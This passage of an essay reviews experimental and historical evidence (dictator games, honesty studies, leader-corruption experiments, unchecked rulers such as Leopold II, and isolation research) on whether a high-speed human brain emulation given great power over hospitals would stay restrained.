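Later experiments make that conclusion look too strong. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, changed only whether the experimenter could link choices to people, and found no significant effect in any of three common games. In Koch and Normann's *Giving in Dictator Games* (2005), some recipients did not know that the money came from a dictator or that they were part of an experiment. Dictators gave them as much as they gave to recipients who knew, so the dictators do not seem to have been seeking a stranger's good opinion. The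 boxes and blank slips in the earlier experiment may themselves have led participants to think that keeping everything was normal.

Feeling entitled to the money seems to matter at least as much as being unobserved. In another of Hoffman and colleagues' experiments, players won the dictator's role by doing well in a quiz on current events and were told they had earned it. They gave almost as little as the anonymous dictators, although the experimenter could see their choices. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, note that even completely anonymous dictators share the money in about 40% of cases. When they had dictators first earn the money by answering test questions, nearly all the anonymous ones kept everything. A manager who believed she had earned her new powers might therefore give less than one who put them down to luck.

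Whether people regard an act as decent also depends on what else they could do. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of many such experiments. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed them and confirmed most of the findings, but also found that dictators give less when they can take some of the stranger's money. Giving nothing is then no longer the meanest choice. Greater power would keep giving the manager worse options, and postponing an operation would look mild compared with some of them.

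Evidence on lying is more encouraging. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, that paid people according to the die rolls or similar outcomes they reported, which nobody else could check. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The paper then used new experiments to test why, and concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. Only the second motive needs an audience, so the manager could lose it completely and still want to be honest.

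All these experiments used small sums and lasted about an hour. A student who keeps ten dollars from a stranger may still be unwilling to leave a sick person untreated, and reporting a die roll honestly doesn't show that a student would resist a temptation that returned every day for years.

### Cooperation with and without punishment

Anonymity hides what people do, whereas power more often leaves it visible but prevents anyone from responding. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter isolated this condition in an experiment published in 2002. They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. Every unit put into a common pot paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so contributing a unit cost the student 0.6 but earned the group 1.6. Groups changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

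In some rounds, students could see what the others had contributed and pay one unit to take three from anyone they chose. In the last of six rounds with punishment, about three-quarters of the students contributed at least 15 units, while in the last of six rounds without it, about three-quarters contributed five or less. The same students played under both conditions, and the pattern held whichever condition came first.

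Many later experiments have found that punishment raises contributions, but not everywhere. Gächter and two colleagues ran the game in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, people also punished those who had contributed generously, and punishment did little to increase cooperation there. Punishment works well only where most people already agree about who deserves it.

Related experiments found that about half of the players are willing to contribute as long as others do, and that they stop when they see others taking advantage of them. Much of the decline without punishment may come from these people giving up, so the result need not mean that people behave well only under threat. This reason for abandoning restraint would not apply to a manager with complete control over her hospitals, because nobody takes advantage of her in this way, but it would apply to a manager whose rivals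 kept getting ahead by postponing difficult patients without penalty.

### Leaders with more followers and more options

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that varied how much power leaders had. The researchers recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and picked 162 of them at random as leaders. Each leader chose how to pay themselves and their followers, who sat in the same room. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader with one follower could choose to gain 50 more points, which reduced the follower's payment by 60. To increase leaders' power, the researchers gave some of them three followers instead of one, and gave some a further option that gained the leader 150 points and reduced the followers' payments by 180 in total.

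Among leaders with one follower and no extra option, 39% chose to enrich themselves at the group's expense. The figure was 61% for those with more followers, 59% for those with the extra option and 78% for those with both.

A second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do. About 81% favoured the default payment, 16% a more generous one and 3% the selfish option. The researchers told everyone these results. The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions each, and partway through, 72 of them gained two more followers and later the extra option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47% of those with little power never chose a selfish option in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those with more power.

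Students who scored higher on a personality test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start. But when they were given more power, their selfish choices increased about as much as other people's. This suggests that a ministry may not get a safe manager by choosing an honest one.

The design changes other things along with power, though. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. Leaders with more followers could make the same profit while doing less harm to any one person. The extra option also tripled the profit, so it gave leaders a larger temptation as well as more freedom. Real power would probably bring both differences too. A manager responsible for ten thousand patients could make each of them wait an extra day, more than 27 years in total, without doing anything to any single patient that she would feel ashamed of.

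*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used the same design with 149 leaders and confirmed half of the result. About 51% of leaders with the extra option divided the money selfishly, compared with 25% of those without it. Having three followers instead of one made no clear difference. The effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included 14 leaders from very small sessions, who might have worked out who their followers were. Giurge and colleagues suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can identify the people they affect.

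They also describe an experiment by Handgraaf and colleagues in which people became more selfish as they gained power over another player, but the effect weakened when the other player was completely powerless. People may feel a responsibility toward someone helpless that they don't feel toward someone who is only weak. If this holds outside the laboratory, absolute power could differ in kind from the partial power that most experiments study, partly in ways that favour restraint.

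Bendahan and colleagues partly explain their findings by citing earlier reports that power makes people worse at seeing other people's points of view. In the best-known experiment, from 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to remember either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then to draw a capital E on their foreheads. A third of those who had remembered having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the others. When a large collaboration called Many Labs 3 repeated the experiment with roughly 3,000 people, it found almost no difference between the groups. Remembering power is a poor substitute for having it, so the failure counts against this way of studying power more than against the idea itself. Still, the original result is not a reliable basis for predicting how an emulated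 manager would think about her patients.

### Whether power changes people, attracts them or reveals them

Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt could describe three different processes. Power might change people, so that a kind manager slowly becomes a callous one. It might attract people who were callous already. Or it might reveal how people would always have behaved if they had been able to.

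Bendahan and colleagues chose their leaders at random, so the attraction of dishonest people to power cannot explain their results. Outside the laboratory that attraction does matter, but its direction varies. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had students in Bangalore report die rolls for money, and found that those who seemed to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, where corruption is rare, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found that those who seemed to cheat were less likely to want them. Public office apparently attracts dishonest people when it gives them a chance to steal. Attraction would play no part if the ministry picked the manager and sped her up, but if a thousand managers competed for the chance, it might matter more than anything that happened to the winner afterwards.

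It is much harder to tell whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like. The essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on the blog Cold Takes, calls a version of this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who must decide how much power to give each daughter while they all still have reasons to please him.

Several findings suggest that power brings out traits people already have. The leaders in the second Swiss experiment became more selfish within minutes, which leaves little time for a change of character. Bendahan and colleagues also cite DeCelles and colleagues (2012), who found that power led to more self-interested behaviour in people who cared less about being moral. On that evidence, choosing managers carefully would help. Results from the personality test of honesty suggested the opposite, perhaps because a questionnaire measures how people behave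 when they have little power.

Other findings suggest that power changes people. Giurge and colleagues asked leaders to reason about moral dilemmas unrelated to the game, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. Leaders who had just learned that they would control three followers put about half a standard deviation less weight on principles of justice and the common good than leaders with one follower. However, the evidence that this shift in reasoning made them more selfish was fragile, and nobody checked whether the shift lasted beyond the session. Mead (2018) proposes a more gradual change, in which power makes people narcissistic, particularly those with high testosterone.

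Bendahan and colleagues found that power raised selfish choices more than twice as much in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. They measured the hormone instead of assigning it, and the result comes from a single experiment. An emulated brain has no glands, so the people running it would have to set its testosterone level. If the result is right, they might change how an emulated manager used her power without realising it.

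One way to test whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like would be to take it away again. If the manager went straight back to treating everyone fairly, power had only given her the opportunity to do otherwise, but if she kept sacrificing difficult patients when she could no longer get away with it, she had changed. As a precaution, vetting people in simulated positions of power would help if power reveals character, while short terms and a return to saved copies would help more if power changes it.

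### Rulers with few checks

Leopold II of Belgium ruled two countries at once, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. In Belgium he had to work with ministers, a parliament and voters. The Congo Free State was his personal possession from 1885 to 1908, and nobody there could vote against him or refuse him money. His agents set rubber quotas for villagers and enforced them by taking hostages and mutilating people. Historians believe that millions died from the violence, hunger and disease that followed. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold treated the Congolese so much worse than the Belgians because he needed the support of many Belgians but hardly any Congolese.

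Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo with the same brain, so a difference in cognitive structure cannot explain why he was more restrained in Belgium. Racism and distance might explain it, since he shared the contempt for Africans that was common among Europeans of his time and never visited the Congo. His restraint in Belgium may have rested partly on sympathy that he did not extend to Africans, and partly on Belgian institutions. He gave up the colony only under pressure from an international campaign.

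Statistical studies of rulers confirm that character matters more when there are fewer checks. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, so the timing of the change was unrelated to their performance. Economic growth often rose or fell after an autocrat died, but did not change detectably after a democratic leader died. Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer studied more than 300 European monarchs, who inherited power instead of seeking it. Able monarchs governed much more successfully than weak ones where they ruled freely, but the difference largely disappeared where parliaments constrained them. Both studies measure how well states did, which is related to a ruler's restraint but very different from it.

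Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden found that the longer dictators stay in office, the more their countries tend to suffer from slow growth, high inflation and weak institutions. Power may have corrupted these rulers over time, but they also grew older, their advisers stopped contradicting them, and the least scrupulous may have been the hardest to remove. The record of long tenures also leaves out rulers who stepped down after, say, eight years because they thought it right.

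In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore for 31 years, as a counterexample, a man with plenty of power who "stayed pretty sane and humble". Lee built a clean and competent government and gave up the premiership voluntarily in 1990. But his government also detained opponents without trial, including the former member of parliament Chia Thye Poh, who was held for more than 22 years. Lee kept enough restraint to avoid looting his country or losing touch with reality, but he showed less restraint towards people who stood in his way.

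One man's career could not settle the question anyway, and Lee was under considerable outside pressure. He faced elections, needed foreign investors and governed a small island with larger neighbours. Every ruler in history has faced some outside pressure. Even Stalin needed officials to carry out his orders, had reason to fear a plot, and knew that he would die.

Some people expect rulers to become kinder once their power is fully secure, because so much historical cruelty served to defeat rivals or take wealth from the poor. A ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth could make everyone comfortable while giving up almost nothing. That seems right about cruelty that comes from fear or need. But dependence has also protected people, since a king who needs taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep his peasants alive. Rulers also have resources to spare only if their own wants are limited. If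 the manager wanted the waiting figure as low as possible, she would have nothing to spare, however much power she had.

Unchecked rulers can also unintentionally cause their subordinates to pursue targets too literally. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the Communist Party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan, promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat deliveries in a year. To meet the target, his officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock and bought animals from other regions. The region delivered the promised amount, but its farming collapsed the following year and Larionov killed himself. The people involved knew what the target was for, but none dared to say that it could not be met. If an emulated manager's staff feared her, they would likewise meet her targets in ways that defeated their purpose.

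Even the most powerful of these rulers thought at human speed and had only one body. Somebody running a thousand times faster would live through the equivalent of a fifty-year reign in about 18 days. The record is therefore better evidence that restraint can fail than that it will last. A person who gave in to a temptation with a king's power would normally find it even easier to give in with an emulation's greater power, unless fear or scarcity had caused the lapse. Even complete restraint in a king is weaker evidence, because he never had the chance to do most of what an emulation could do.

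### The loss of ordinary company

An emulated person would also be cut off from other people, which might affect her restraint even if she had no power. At a thousand times human speed, the manager would live through ten years in less than four days, and she might struggle to remember her husband's voice before he noticed any change in her.

People left alone soon develop a strong need for company. In 2020 Livia Tomova and colleagues reported that after ten hours alone, people's brains responded to pictures of social activities much as hungry people's brains respond to pictures of food. The manager would go through those ten hours in 36 seconds of outside time. A faithful emulation would presumably feel the same craving, and someone who badly wants company may agree to things to get it.

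Some old experiments suggest that isolation can also weaken judgement. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room with a constant hum in the background, wearing goggles that let in only blurred light. Most gave up within a few days. Those who listened to recordings arguing for ghosts and telepathy became more interested in the subject than students who heard the same recordings in ordinary conditions. However, the isolated students had almost nothing to see or hear, while an emulated manager could have as much of both as she liked.

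Evidence from prisons covers longer periods but is less clear. Fatos Kaba and colleagues studied New York City's jails and found that about 7% of admissions involved solitary confinement, but that this group accounted for more than half of all acts of self-harm. Guards often isolate people who are already disturbed or hard to control, so isolation may not have caused all of the difference. In Colorado, Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed about 250 prisoners for a year and were surprised to find that those in solitary confinement did not generally get worse. Critics dispute how the study measured the prisoners' condition. Self-harm and distress are also different from a loss of scruples, and hardly anyone has tested whether isolated people become less honest or less kind.

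A small group of companions would help, but it might create a new problem. In the Mars-500 project, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, with their messages delayed to imitate the distance from Earth. Mathias Basner and colleagues report that the crew had more conflicts with mission control than with one another. The manager would deal with the ministry's officials much as the crew dealt with mission control, but with far longer delays. She and her fellow emulations could get on well together but come to see the officials, and the patients they spoke for, as slow and unreasonable outsiders.

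It would also matter whether an emulated manager controlled her companions, because they can correct her only if they are free to argue, sulk or leave. Powerful people already lose some of this correction when everyone around them wants something from them. A manager who could pause her companions, or restart them from before an argument, would lose all of it.
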